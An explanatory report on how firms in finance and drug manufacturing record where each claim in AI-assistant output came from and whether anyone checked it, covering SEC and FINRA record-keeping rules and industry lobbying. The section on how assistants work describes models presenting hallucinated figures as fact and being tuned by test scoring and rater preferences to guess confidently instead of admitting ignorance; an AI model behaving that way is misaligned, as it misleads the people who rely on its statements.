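# Record-keeping of claim provenance for AI assistants in regulated workplaces

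## What is a record of claim provenance, and what is it for?

A record of claim provenance is evidence of where each statement in a piece of work came from and what anyone did to check it. The practice is older than AI. Auditors mark the figures they have traced to invoices, and a second person in a drug factory signs to confirm a critical weighing. AI assistants, which answer questions and draft documents on request, make the practice newly important because they produce finished prose in which readers can no longer see where each statement came from.

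In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a brokerage asks an assistant for a one-page memo on a smaller broker that the firm wants to do business with. According to the draft, the smaller broker's latest filing shows net capital (roughly, liquid assets minus debts) of $410,000, the rule for brokers of its kind requires at least $250,000, and the broker therefore has $160,000 to spare. The analyst reads the draft, fixes a heading and passes it to a supervisor, who approves it. The firm then signs a contract. A year later, an inspector asks which of these three statements anyone had checked before the firm signed. The firm cannot answer, although it still has the memo, the approval and the whole exchange with the assistant.

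Memos like this are now ordinary work. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, lists three uses of AI that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages, had described a year earlier: summarising several sources in one document, analysing separate sets of data, and retrieving policies. The invented memo involves all three. *GenAI*, FINRA's guidance for 2026, identifies summarising and extracting information as the most common use among member firms.

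Estimates of how many firms work this way vary. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's members have told it they use generative AI, the kind that writes text, double the share a year earlier. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives much higher figures. It found that 71% of the financial firms in its survey are adopting generative AI and 52% are adopting agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. But more than half of the surveyed firms are fintechs, and "adopting" includes trying out. Pilots made up 29 of the 52 percentage points for agents. FINRA's figure is probably the better guide to American brokerages, though it covers only what firms have reported.

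The evidence for drug manufacturing is thinner, and most of it comes from the industry itself. In the *2026 State of Validation report* from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), 39% of respondents were using or evaluating AI in validation, the work of proving that equipment and software do what they should. An earlier ISPE survey, from late 2024 and early 2025, suggests that much of this was evaluation. Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues (2025), in *Pharma 4.0*, found that AI had the most pilot projects of the technologies they asked about but relatively few working installations. The AI categories in both surveys are also broader than writing assistants. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* found mainly industry reports and few peer-reviewed studies on language models in pharmaceutical quality work.

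### Claims, checks and reliance

A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself, such as a figure, a date or a legal requirement. The memo's argument depends on three claims. A sentence can contain more than one. For example, "the broker, founded in 1998, had net capital of $410,000" contains two, and checking the capital does not verify the founding date.

Claim provenance is where a claim came from: the model that produced it, the prompt (the user's instruction), the source passages in the model's input, and any edits people made later. Verification is checking the claim against evidence other than the assistant's own statements, for instance by opening the filing and comparing the number. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't count, however firm the reply, and neither does reading the draft and finding it sensible, which is all the analyst in the example did. Reliance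 is the moment when a person or a system acts on the claim, for instance by sending, signing or releasing something. In the example, reliance came with the contract.

A claim can have some of these without the others. Suppose the assistant linked to the right page of the filing and nobody opened it. The $410,000 then has a source but hasn't been verified. Or suppose the analyst compared the $250,000 with an out-of-date copy of the rule. That claim was checked and is still wrong, and an honest entry about the check would show what the analyst did and how the mistake got through. The assistant might also have produced the correct minimum with no document in view, in which case the claim is true but can't be traced to a source passage. Even a careful check on Thursday comes too late for a contract that the firm signed on Tuesday.

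The $160,000 is a harder case because it doesn't appear in any source. Its provenance is the other two claims and the subtraction that combines them. To verify it, someone has to verify both claims and then check whether the subtraction is justified. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the result may be out of date, because the filing may give the broker's capital at the end of December while the firm is signing in June.

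The same applies outside finance. A drug manufacturer, for example, writes a deviation report when production departs from approved procedure. An assistant's draft of the report might contain a temperature reading, the procedure's limit, and the conclusion that the batch is unharmed. The quality unit, the department that must approve or reject batches, relies on these claims when it releases the batch for sale.

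### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is built around a language model. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, and no step in this loop looks anything up. If the sentence so far reads "brokers of this kind must hold at least", the model gives higher probabilities to amounts like those that followed similar phrases in its training text. A wrong amount that resembles them can be nearly as probable as the correct one.

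Most workplace assistants therefore add retrieval. Before the model writes, search software finds passages in the firm's files or on the web and places them in the prompt. The filing's real figure is then much more likely to appear in the draft, because it is part of the text that the model continues, but errors are still possible. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models wrote fluent text that misstated the records it described. In other experiments, models asked to judge whether a statement followed from a given passage sometimes relied on whether the statement was familiar from training. If a rule was recently amended, the retrieved passage may have the new minimum while years of training text have the old one, and the draft may then give the old minimum beside a link to the new rule.

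An assistant can also call tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a sum, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the text for the model to continue from. If the model uses a calculator, the memo's subtraction will be right, but the model still predicts which numbers to subtract and the sentence that reports the result. Agents make many such calls in sequence, and each step takes the output of earlier steps as given, so the system in effect relies on its own claims before any person has seen them. FINRA warns that these long chains are hard to trace, and its newer report, as Almazora describes it, adds that agents can compound hallucinated errors.

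A hallucination, in this usage, is false or misleading output that the model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation. A model will produce some plausible false statements when its training text gives it no way to tell them from true ones. Later stages of training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model tuned to do well on such tests will always guess. If the test instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would improve the expected score only when the guess was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the makers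 of the leading tests to change their scoring along these lines.

Human ratings have a similar effect. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The paper adds that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading. Better scoring may not eliminate hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala that, for certain kinds of fact, even a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must hallucinate at some minimum rate.

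AI assistants produce text that mixes copied, paraphrased and invented statements, sometimes in one sentence. Take the sentence "The broker reported net capital of $410,000, well above its requirement, and its auditor raised no concerns". The number might come from the filing, the comparison might loosely restate the rule, and the remark about the auditor might have no source. All three read equally well. ISPE wants drug companies to teach their staff that "a confident answer is not the same as a verified answer". A lower error rate would help a firm on average, but its analysts still wouldn't know which part of a sentence to doubt.

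### Logs, records and audit trails

People use the terms "log", "record" and "audit trail" loosely, but the differences matter during an inspection. A log is a list of events that software writes down automatically, such as a user sending a prompt to a particular version of the model at 10:02 and the software retrieving two files at 10:03. Many systems delete their logs on a schedule. A record is information that a firm must keep, or chooses to keep, as evidence of what it did. A log becomes a record when the firm keeps it for that purpose, but records can also come from other sources, such as a reviewer's initials in a margin. An audit trail is a time-ordered history of who created, changed or approved something. For the memo, it would run from the assistant's draft through the analyst's new heading to the supervisor's approval.

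The brokerage in the example could have had all of these and been no better off, because they don't show that a claim was checked unless someone records the check. Software may log that the analyst opened the filing, but it cannot log that the analyst found the right line and compared the number. For that the firm needs a verification record, an entry that links a particular claim to a particular check. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people review the outputs. The stored prompts and version numbers would give the brokerage much of each claim's provenance. The review would be verification if the reviewer consulted the evidence, but FINRA does not suggest recording what the reviewer looked at for each claim.

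A firm can keep records for each session (one exchange with the assistant), each document or each claim. An inspector could learn quite different things about the memo from each kind of record.

| Level | What the firm keeps | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Prompts, answers, model version, retrieved files, times | That the $250,000 came from the assistant, and which documents the model had in view |
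| Document | Versions of the memo, edits, approvals | Who changed the memo, who approved it and when |
| Claim | Each claim with its source, any check and the result | Whether anyone compared the $250,000 with the rule before the firm signed |

Session records take the least work because software produces them automatically, but they stop when the analyst pastes the answer into another program. Document records cover what happens next, but a supervisor's approval applies to the whole page, including any figures that nobody checked. The inspector can find out whether a particular figure was checked only from claim records, which require a person or software to do a little work for every statement. The firm still needs the other records. It needs the time of the approval as well as the time of the check to show that the check came before the contract, and it needs the session record to show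 how a wrong figure got into the draft.

### Who uses the record

The supervisor is the only user who reads the record in time to prevent a mistake. If the memo had come with a claim-level record, the supervisor would have seen that nobody had looked up the rule, and could have sent the draft back or spent five minutes checking the rule instead of rereading the whole page.

An inspector checks afterwards whether the firm followed its own procedures and the law. Firms and regulators disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators put the main responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of industry respondents, who most often preferred to decide case by case. A firm that expects to share the blame with its software vendor may find that its regulator holds it mainly responsible, and it will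 then want evidence of its own diligence.

If the smaller broker fails and a client sues, a court may later examine the record. The dispute will then be about what the firm knew on the day it signed, and an entry from that day is better evidence than an analyst's recollection two years later. The record can also hurt the firm, because a blank beside the $250,000 is good evidence that nobody checked the figure. This is one reason a firm might prefer not to keep such records unless a rule requires it to.

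The firm itself also needs these records when it finds an error. If the $250,000 figure was wrong, the firm urgently needs to find out where else it was used, since other analysts may have asked the same assistant the same question and received the same answer. Claim-level records let the firm search for every document that used the figure, so that nobody has to reread the memos. Drug manufacturers have similar problems even without AI. *Digitalisation in European pharmaceutical manufacturing* (Fahom, Wynn and Allison, 2026) describes companies that own modern digital systems but still depend partly on spreadsheets, emails, screenshots and paper. It warns that where data are inconsistent or hard to trace, staff may struggle to reconstruct what happened to a batch or to justify having released it.

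## Must a financial firm keep what the assistant was asked and what it answered?

The brokerage in the example still had its whole exchange with the assistant, but American law may not have required the firm to keep it. The record-keeping rules clearly cover some of what assistants write, such as answers to customers. Regulators have not decided whether an employee's prompts and the replies to them are also records, and lawyers can argue either way. The industry's main trade association has asked for an exemption.

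### What a brokerage must create and keep

Two rules under the Securities Exchange Act govern the books of American brokerages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted both in 1940, according to its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025).

*Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, on eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), is the text of Rule 17a-3, which lists the records a firm has to create. These include daily lists of trades and cash movements, ledgers, customers' account details, and a memorandum of every order with its terms, time and price. The firm must also compute its net capital at least once a month. The list doesn't mention AI or include anything resembling a prompt. If an AI agent placed trades for customers, the firm would still need a memorandum for each order,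 with the name of any employee responsible for the account, but it wouldn't have to record how the agent arrived at the trade.

Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires firms to keep trade lists and ledgers for six years, and order memoranda and most other items for three. For the first two years, the records must be in an easily accessible place. The rule also covers documents that nobody was required to create. Paragraph (b)(4), which is central to the argument about AI, requires firms to keep for three years all communications they receive or send, any approvals of them, and "inter-office memoranda and communications", provided that they relate to the firm's "business as such". The rule does not define "business as such", except to say that it includes dealing in certain swaps.

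Several kinds of text that an assistant might help to write therefore fall under the rule already, whatever the status of prompts.

| Text | Must a brokerage keep it? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply to a customer | Yes, as a communication with the public | Three years |
| A memo or email from one employee to another | Yes, if it relates to the firm's business as such | Three years |
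| A supervisory procedure that the firm has adopted | Yes | Until three years after the firm stops using it |
| An exchange with an assistant about the firm's own net capital computation | Probably, as a working paper | Three years |
| Any other prompt and reply that stay inside the assistant | Disputed | Three years, if they are records |

The entry on working papers comes from a separate paragraph, (b)(5), which requires firms to keep their net capital computations and the working papers behind them. A working paper doesn't have to be a communication, so an accountant who used an assistant to compute the firm's own capital would have trouble arguing that the exchange was disposable. The analyst's memo was about another broker's capital, so (b)(5) doesn't help an inspector in that case. The firm had to keep the memo and the supervisor's approval, but it is uncertain whether it also had to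 keep the exchange behind them.

If prompts are records, the firm also has to store them in a way that SEC Rule 17a-4 allows. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms have had two options for electronic records: storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or ordinary storage with an audit trail. The audit trail must cover every change and deletion, including the time, the person responsible if there is one, and enough information to re-create the original. A chat history that the user can delete at will meets neither standard. An outside company that holds the records generally has to file a signed undertaking with the SEC about access to them, which some cloud companies refuse to do, according to *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) by SIFMA, the trade association for American brokerages, investment banks and asset managers.

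### Investment advisers and European firms

Investment advisers, who are paid for advice rather than for carrying out trades, are covered by Rule 204-2(a)(7) under the Investment Advisers Act. The rule lists specific subjects, whereas the brokerage rule refers to "business as such". Advisers must keep written communications about recommendations and advice (given or proposed), movements of money or securities, orders, and investment performance. They must keep these for five years from the end of the financial year of the last entry. Because the brokerage rule sets a different period, a company registered as both broker and adviser has to sort its messages between the two periods or keep everything for the longer one. SIFMA says sorting them is practically impossible.

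The list of subjects makes some AI cases easier. If an adviser's analyst asks an assistant whether a bond suits a client, the exchange is about advice, so there is no need to debate what "business as such" means. But the rule still applies only to written communications that the adviser sends or receives, and it remains unclear whether a person can "communicate" with software.

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms must record telephone calls and keep electronic communications that relate to client orders or to dealing on their own account, even when no deal follows. They must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has similar rules. The analyst's exchange about a prospective business partner would probably fall outside these provisions unless it led up to a trade. But the EU and the UK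 also require firms to keep records good enough for the regulator to check that they obeyed the rules, and a regulator could invoke that general duty to ask for an exchange with an assistant.

### Can an employee communicate with software?

In *AI Prompts and Responses*, an article in Business Law Today, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who asks a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and the officer admits keeping neither the prompts nor the replies. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and to supervise the officer. Whether the records charge would succeed depends mostly on how the terms "communications" and "business as such" are interpreted.

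The firm's best argument is that an employee using the assistant is giving commands to software, not communicating with another person. Diamond and Sheridan compare a prompt with a query in a research database or an instruction to a spreadsheet, which firms don't generally treat as communications. The comparison works well for a request like "shorten this paragraph", but less well when the reply is a page of analysis that the employee would once have got from a colleague by email. The wording of the rule doesn't settle the matter either. In paragraph (b)(4), "communications" includes sales scripts, which aren't messages until staff read them aloud. A lawyer could cite this as evidence that the word is broad, or argue that the SEC had to name scripts because the word would not otherwise have covered them.

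The firm could also argue that a compliance procedure has nothing to do with its business as such, which is trading securities. A federal court in Illinois considered a similar argument in February 2026, in *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*. Arete had failed to keep text messages about outside sales activities and compliance matters. It argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some of the texts did not relate to its securities business. Diamond and Sheridan report that it lost on both points. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because it concerned text messages, it leaves open whether a prompt is a communication at all. But it makes it risky to delete a record on the grounds that it only concerned compliance. The argument would be weaker still for the analyst's memo, because choosing which brokers to deal with is much closer to the trading business than drafting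 a procedure.

The phrase in brackets, "including inter-office memoranda and communications", seems to give the firm only a weak further argument. The argument is that a memorandum, like a prompt, can be one-sided, and the SEC would have named other one-sided texts if it had wanted firms to keep them. But drafters normally use "including" to introduce examples, and the brackets also contain the general word "communications".

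On FINRA's side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt to a public assistant is an indirect communication with the company that runs it, whose employees maintain the system and may sometimes read what users type. They cite OpenAI's terms of use and a February 2026 ruling that denied legal privilege to documents from an AI system. But a cloud spreadsheet also sends what the user types to a company with employees. The argument would also make the duty to keep a prompt depend on where the model runs, since the same prompt would be a record if it went to a vendor's servers but not if it stayed on the firm's own.

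FINRA's published answers to questions about advertising are better evidence. Under them, firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI generates them, and must keep what they make available to investors through interactive platforms. A firm must therefore keep what customers ask its chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Although the answers from FINRA show that a communication doesn't need a human author, they leave open whether it needs a human recipient, and the compliance officer's prompts had none.

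Two more arguments favour keeping prompts. One is that an exchange with an assistant looks like a conversation. The other is that the SEC applies its rules regardless of technology. The SEC did say in 2022 that it wanted Rule 17a-4 to be more technology-neutral, but that rulemaking was about electronic storage, so it doesn't settle whether a prompt is a message.

The other, much stronger argument is based on the purpose of record-keeping rules, which is to let inspectors reconstruct what a firm did. The officer's prompts would show how much thought went into the procedure and where it went wrong, as work papers or internal memos once did. If firms may delete the prompts, staff can hide shortcuts by using an assistant to take them. However, Rule 17a-4 lists categories of records and has no general clause covering whatever an inspector might find useful. Firms also don't have to keep a record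 of most corridor conversations, which can be just as revealing.

The argument for deletion depends almost entirely on the ordinary meaning of "communication", while the argument for retention depends on the rule's purpose. A court that started with the text could well side with the firm, but an inspector is likely to start with the purpose. Diamond and Sheridan expect no clear answer from either regulator, and advise firms that want little compliance risk to limit business use to approved, supervised platforms that keep prompts and replies. Debevoise suggests that firms provide approved tools and train their staff, to reduce unsupervised use. Following this advice would have helped the imaginary firm even if its prompts were not legally records, because the firm would at least have known how its procedure was written.

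### What FINRA suggests

In its 2026 oversight report, released in December 2025, FINRA suggests but does not require that firms store prompts and outputs and track model versions. It lists these steps among things that firms "may want to consider" and writes that monitoring "may include" them. Their stated aim is to confirm that the tool keeps working as expected and produces compliant behaviour. FINRA does not present them as an interpretation of Rule 17a-4.

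In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, describes six types of agent that member firms are beginning to explore, from conversational helpers to systems that execute trades. Ruppert reminds readers that the existing rules still apply, and the post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new legal requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

FINRA published the 2027 edition of its oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora, FINRA warns in the report that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation. It suggests, but does not require, safeguards such as detailed activity logs, narrow access to the firm's systems, no access to trading or payment systems, and clear authority to shut an agent down. The advice on logs is more specific than a year earlier, when FINRA only asked firms to think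 about "how to track agent actions and decisions".

As of mid-2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had adopted retention requirements specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The article reports the views of a panel assembled by Red Oak, a technology company. The panellists said that existing duties on supervision, communications and records generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak may have a commercial interest in the subject, but this point agrees with what FINRA itself says.

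Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to promptly hand over the records they must keep, and any other records that the SEC has power to examine and asks for. Those other records may well include a prompt log that a firm keeps voluntarily, as FINRA suggests. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against keeping one. But a firm with no logs may struggle to explain to an inspector how it supervises a tool that its staff use every day.

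### The industry's case for keeping less

Penalties for "off-channel" messaging have strongly shaped the industry's views on record-keeping. Staff at many firms had discussed business by text message and on apps that their employers did not capture, so the firms could not produce the messages. The SEC brought over 90 cases and imposed more than $2.2 billion in penalties, by SIFMA's count. SIFMA complains that the SEC applied strict liability, meaning a missing message was a violation however hard the firm had tried to prevent it. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, also criticised the settlements.

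In an October 2025 letter, SIFMA asked the SEC to narrow its record-keeping rules. Under its proposal, brokerages would mainly keep written messages with customers that relate substantively to the securities business, and the phrase "business as such" would no longer determine what they keep. A firm with reasonable policies would not break the rule merely by losing a message, and advisers would keep communications for three years, as brokers do. SIFMA also asked the SEC to exclude "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools". It argued that these aren't communications between natural persons, which is the best argument for Diamond and Sheridan's imaginary firm.

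The draft rule at the back of SIFMA's letter would exclude prompts without naming them, because it covers only messages between certain kinds of people. This limit has wider effects than the letter's discussion of AI suggests. Messages with customers would count only if the person at the firm's end had to register with the brokerage. A chatbot is not such a person, so its replies to customers would seem to fall outside Rule 17a-4(b)(4), although FINRA's own rules might still require the firm to keep them. Inside the firm, only messages to several registered people would count. The analyst sent the memo to one supervisor, so under SIFMA's draft the brokerage might have been free to delete the memo and the approval as well as the prompts. SIFMA responds to such concerns that firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep whatever they needed for that purpose.

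In May 2026, SIFMA followed up with figures on what the present rules cost. Its *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* draws on what it calls "small informal surveys" of brokerages and advisers. The brokerages ranged from fewer than 500 employees to more than 20,000, but SIFMA does not give the number of respondents. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Brokerages' annual storage costs ran from $80,000 to about $37 million, and the staff time spent on retention ran from 2,000 hours a year at smaller firms to 42,320 at a large one. The surveys also found that 44% of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had decided they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents.

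The 44% figure is the most interesting because it suggests that vague rules lead firms to keep everything. But without the sample size, we can't tell whether it means four firms out of nine or 44 out of 100. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong or at least unclear. SIFMA infers from the 28 million figure that large firms keep over a trillion communications a year. But a firm that keeps 28 million each weekday keeps about 7 billion a year, so it would take about 140 such firms to reach a trillion. If the $37 million storage bill belongs to a firm with that volume, it comes to about half a cent per new message.

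The survey provides less evidence on AI. Respondents said they were spending time and legal fees on generative AI and AI-written documents, and one reported that senior leaders at times spend 10–15% of their time on such issues. But SIFMA gives no separate figures for the volume or cost of stored prompts and replies. Its savings estimates are for other changes, such as limiting retention to messages to or from registered people, which it estimates would cut the volume by 15–45%. The survey therefore supports a general complaint about over-retention, but it doesn't show how much firms would save by discarding their exchanges with assistants.

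Other groups want relief without asking for the same exemption. ICI's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) announces a letter of 1 May 2026 from the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund managers, and the Investment Adviser Association (IAA). They want the SEC to update the 1961 adviser rule, avoid strict liability, and create a safe harbour for firms that make a serious effort to comply. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but its warning about privacy and cybersecurity is relevant. Employees may paste client details into prompts, and several years of stored prompts would be an attractive target for thieves.

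### The case against narrowing the rules

SEC Sentinel's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), on a blog by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives two reasons why some people at the SEC may resist SIFMA's proposal. The agency formally modernised Rule 17a-4 as recently as October 2022, and it has consistently maintained that it needs thorough records for inspections and enforcement. The post also notes that public statements by the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and by Peirce and Uyeda suggest that they may be receptive.

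Critics stress that the off-channel cases revealed no direct harm to investors, and ICI quotes the SEC's current leadership saying so. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the firms failed to keep messages that might have shown harm. If firms also routinely deleted prompts, inspectors would seldom be able to show that an assistant's error had misled a customer, and the lack of such cases might be mistaken for proof that nobody needed the prompts.

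Enforcement is milder than it was. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely, under the present administration, to seek large penalties from firms that don't treat their use of generative AI as creating records. But Wingfield (2026), in *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era*, warns brokerages not to mistake the SEC's softer approach for a change in what regulators care about. If a prompt from December 2026 is a record, the firm has to keep it until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term. A new SEC chair may take a stricter view by then, and the firm couldn't re-create any logs it had deleted.

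The SEC may yet settle part of this by changing the rule. *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (ThinkAdvisor, July 2026) reported that the agency had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". The SEC does not appear to have issued either by early December, and it often misses the target dates on its agenda. Even if the phrase disappears, the SEC will still have to say whether an exchange with software is a communication. The public must also have a chance to comment on any proposal before the SEC can adopt a final rule.

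### What a complete prompt log would leave out

Suppose the SEC required firms to keep every prompt and reply, and the brokerage kept them all. The inspector could see from the log when the assistant gave $250,000 as the minimum, but not whether the analyst then checked that figure against the current rule in a web browser. The assistant's software would not record a check made outside the assistant.

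The log might even contain something that looks like a check. If the analyst typed "are you sure about the minimum?" and the assistant said yes, an inspector would find both messages, with accurate times, but no evidence that anyone had checked the minimum against a source.

The storage provisions don't fill this gap. Rule 17a-4 requires an electronic system to verify automatically the completeness and accuracy of "the processes for storing and retaining records". A system can meet that requirement while preserving a wrong figure unchanged for three years. Firms that choose the audit-trail method keep a history of changes to the stored record. That history would show whether someone had later altered the assistant's answer, but not whether the original answer was right.

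The human review that FINRA suggests leaves the same gap, because it is meant to monitor whether the tool works. A brokerage could store every exchange, note every change of model and have an expert examine a hundred answers a month. It would then have a fair idea of how often the assistant gets capital requirements wrong. But unless the sample included the memo, the firm would still have no evidence that anyone had checked the $250,000 against the rule before it signed the contract.

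## Which financial rules already demand proof that a statement was checked?

Some financial rules come closer than Rule 17a-4 to requiring evidence that someone checked a statement, because they deal with the truth of what a firm publishes or the quality of the work behind it. Only the American audit documentation standard requires a record of the check itself, and only for the items an auditor chose to test.

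Suppose a fund returned 9.4% last year and its benchmark, the market index against which investors judge it, returned 7.3%. An assistant drafting a fact sheet writes that the fund beat its benchmark by 2.1 percentage points. The subtraction is right, but the 9.4% might be the return before fees. If fees took 0.9 points, investors beat the index by only 1.2 points. The index figure might also leave out dividends or cover a slightly different period. A proper check would cover the fees, dividends and dates as well as the subtraction.

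| Rule | Who keeps the record | What the duty attaches to | What the record must contain about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC marketing rule | Investment adviser | Each material statement of fact | Nothing specific |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Brokerage | Each communication | Who approved it and when, and the source of any chart |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokerage | Each message reviewed | Who reviewed it, when, and any action on serious problems |
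| Model risk guidance | Bank | Each model | Tests of the model (generative AI is out of scope) |
| Audit standard AS 1215 | Auditor | Each audit procedure | What the auditor did, to which items, with what result, and who reviewed it |

### The marketing rule and proof on demand

Rule 206(4)-1 under the Investment Advisers Act, which the SEC adopted in December 2020, governs advertisements by registered advisers. An advertisement may not include a material statement of fact unless the adviser has a reasonable basis for believing that it could substantiate the statement if the SEC asked. This requirement is separate from the rule's ban on untrue statements. If an AI assistant produced a figure with no document in view, and the adviser had no data to support it, advertising the figure would violate the rule even if it later proved correct.

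No other securities rule discussed here attaches a duty to a single statement in this way. But the duty concerns what an adviser can prove, and an adviser may be able to prove a statement nobody has checked. A firm whose software calculates the fund's return every night could argue that it had every reason to expect it could prove the figure, even though no employee had compared the draft with the software's output. That argument would probably satisfy the substantiation requirement if the figure was right, but the firm would still face the ban on untrue statements if it was wrong.

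The rule does not require advisers to record that they checked a statement. In the release that adopted it, the SEC suggested that an adviser could write down the basis for its belief at the time of the advertisement, or adopt policies on how to meet the requirement. The SEC left the choice to advisers, but said it would presume an adviser had no reasonable basis if it could not substantiate a statement on request. Keeping no record is therefore risky, even though it does not in itself breach this rule.

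The rules are stricter for performance figures. Rule 204-2(a)(16) requires advisers to keep the working papers that show how they calculated the performance they advertise. An adviser to a private fund would therefore have the workings for the 9.4%, but might have nothing on file for the index, whose return it did not calculate. (Advertising for mutual funds falls under separate SEC rules.) The working papers also support only the calculation, not the sentence reporting it, so the adviser would hold the same papers if the assistant had misread them and written 2.7. Advisers have no equivalent duty to keep workings for other kinds of statement, such as a claim that every portfolio manager holds a certain qualification.

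### What a principal's approval records

Brokerages have to record more about each document than about the statements in it. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a registered principal (a manager with a FINRA qualification to supervise) must approve most "retail communications" before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written one that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy, the dates of first and last use, the principal's name and the date of approval. If no principal approved the communication in advance, the firm must instead keep the name of whoever prepared or distributed it.

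Rule 2210 also requires firms to record the source of any "statistical table, chart, graph or other illustration". This covers a bar chart of the two returns in the fact sheet, but not the same comparison written by the assistant as a sentence. For a mutual fund, another paragraph of the rule may cover that sentence, because it requires firms to keep a copy of the ranking or performance used in any "performance comparison" of a registered fund. The rule on filing such material with FINRA mentions comparisons with other funds, but the record-keeping paragraph has no such limit, so a comparison with an index probably counts.

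The brokerage's file would then contain the 9.4%, the 7.3%, a principal's name and a date. An inspector could repeat the subtraction in seconds, but the file would not show whether the principal had done the subtraction or asked if the 9.4% was before or after fees.

Approval is also weak evidence that a document is sound. A principal has to approve anything a firm files with FINRA's advertising department. The department reviewed 177,399 required filings between 2023 and 2025, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). It found faults in 24% of the 4,501 that firms filed before first use, and in 10% of the rest. If the firms followed the rule, roughly 18,000 faulty communications had a principal's name and date attached. These faults include technical violations, and FINRA doesn't report how many involved a wrong figure. The numbers also don't show how carefully the principals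 read what they approved.

### Recording the source instead of the basis

FINRA recently considered and then dropped a requirement for records that would come much closer to proving a statement was checked. Rule 2210 had long banned most predictions of investment performance. In February 2026, FINRA proposed allowing projections and targeted returns if firms had a reasonable basis for the criteria and assumptions behind them and kept written records supporting that basis.

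Trade groups and other commenters objected that the requirement was burdensome and duplicated existing standards. Brokerages often pass on a fund manager's projections, and SIFMA said that these third parties often don't supply enough information to judge whether the projections are reasonable. In its June response to the comments, FINRA (2026) withdrew the express requirement. It argued that its general standards already rule out unreasonable projections, and said it could not think of a case in which a projection without a reasonable basis would meet them. Firms would keep information about the source instead of records supporting the basis.

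The SEC approved the amended version in October (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). The new provision wouldn't apply to the 2.1 figure, because it describes the past. It would apply if the assistant added that the manager was targeting the same margin next year, and the firm generally couldn't send that sentence to a mass retail audience.

Sensibly, FINRA would not generally expect a brokerage to verify every assumption in someone else's projection, but would expect it to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the projection. The new record covers the projection's provenance but not that evaluation. An entry such as "sponsor's presentation, page 12" would seem to satisfy the source requirement, and a firm could write it without evaluating anything. The version that FINRA dropped would have been closer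 to a record of verification.

In its comments, the trade group MMI suggested an alternative: letting firms that are both brokers and advisers rely on the records they already keep under the marketing rule, with a brief memorandum on the brokerage's own review where appropriate. FINRA replied that it could not say categorically that advisers' records would be enough, since the two sets of record-keeping rules differ. It did not take up the memorandum idea.

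### The proposal to end mandatory approval

FINRA's Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, would change the approval record by having each brokerage decide, in written procedures, which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. A firm that exempted some categories would have to train its staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and give that evidence to FINRA on request. Brokerages already work this way when they write to institutional investors.

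FINRA's two main reasons are AI and social media. Whether an AI-written message needs approval today depends on how many people receive it and whether it recommends or promotes something, and a firm may not know this in advance. The speed and volume of AI-generated text make this harder. Commenters also told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval doesn't fit with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications.

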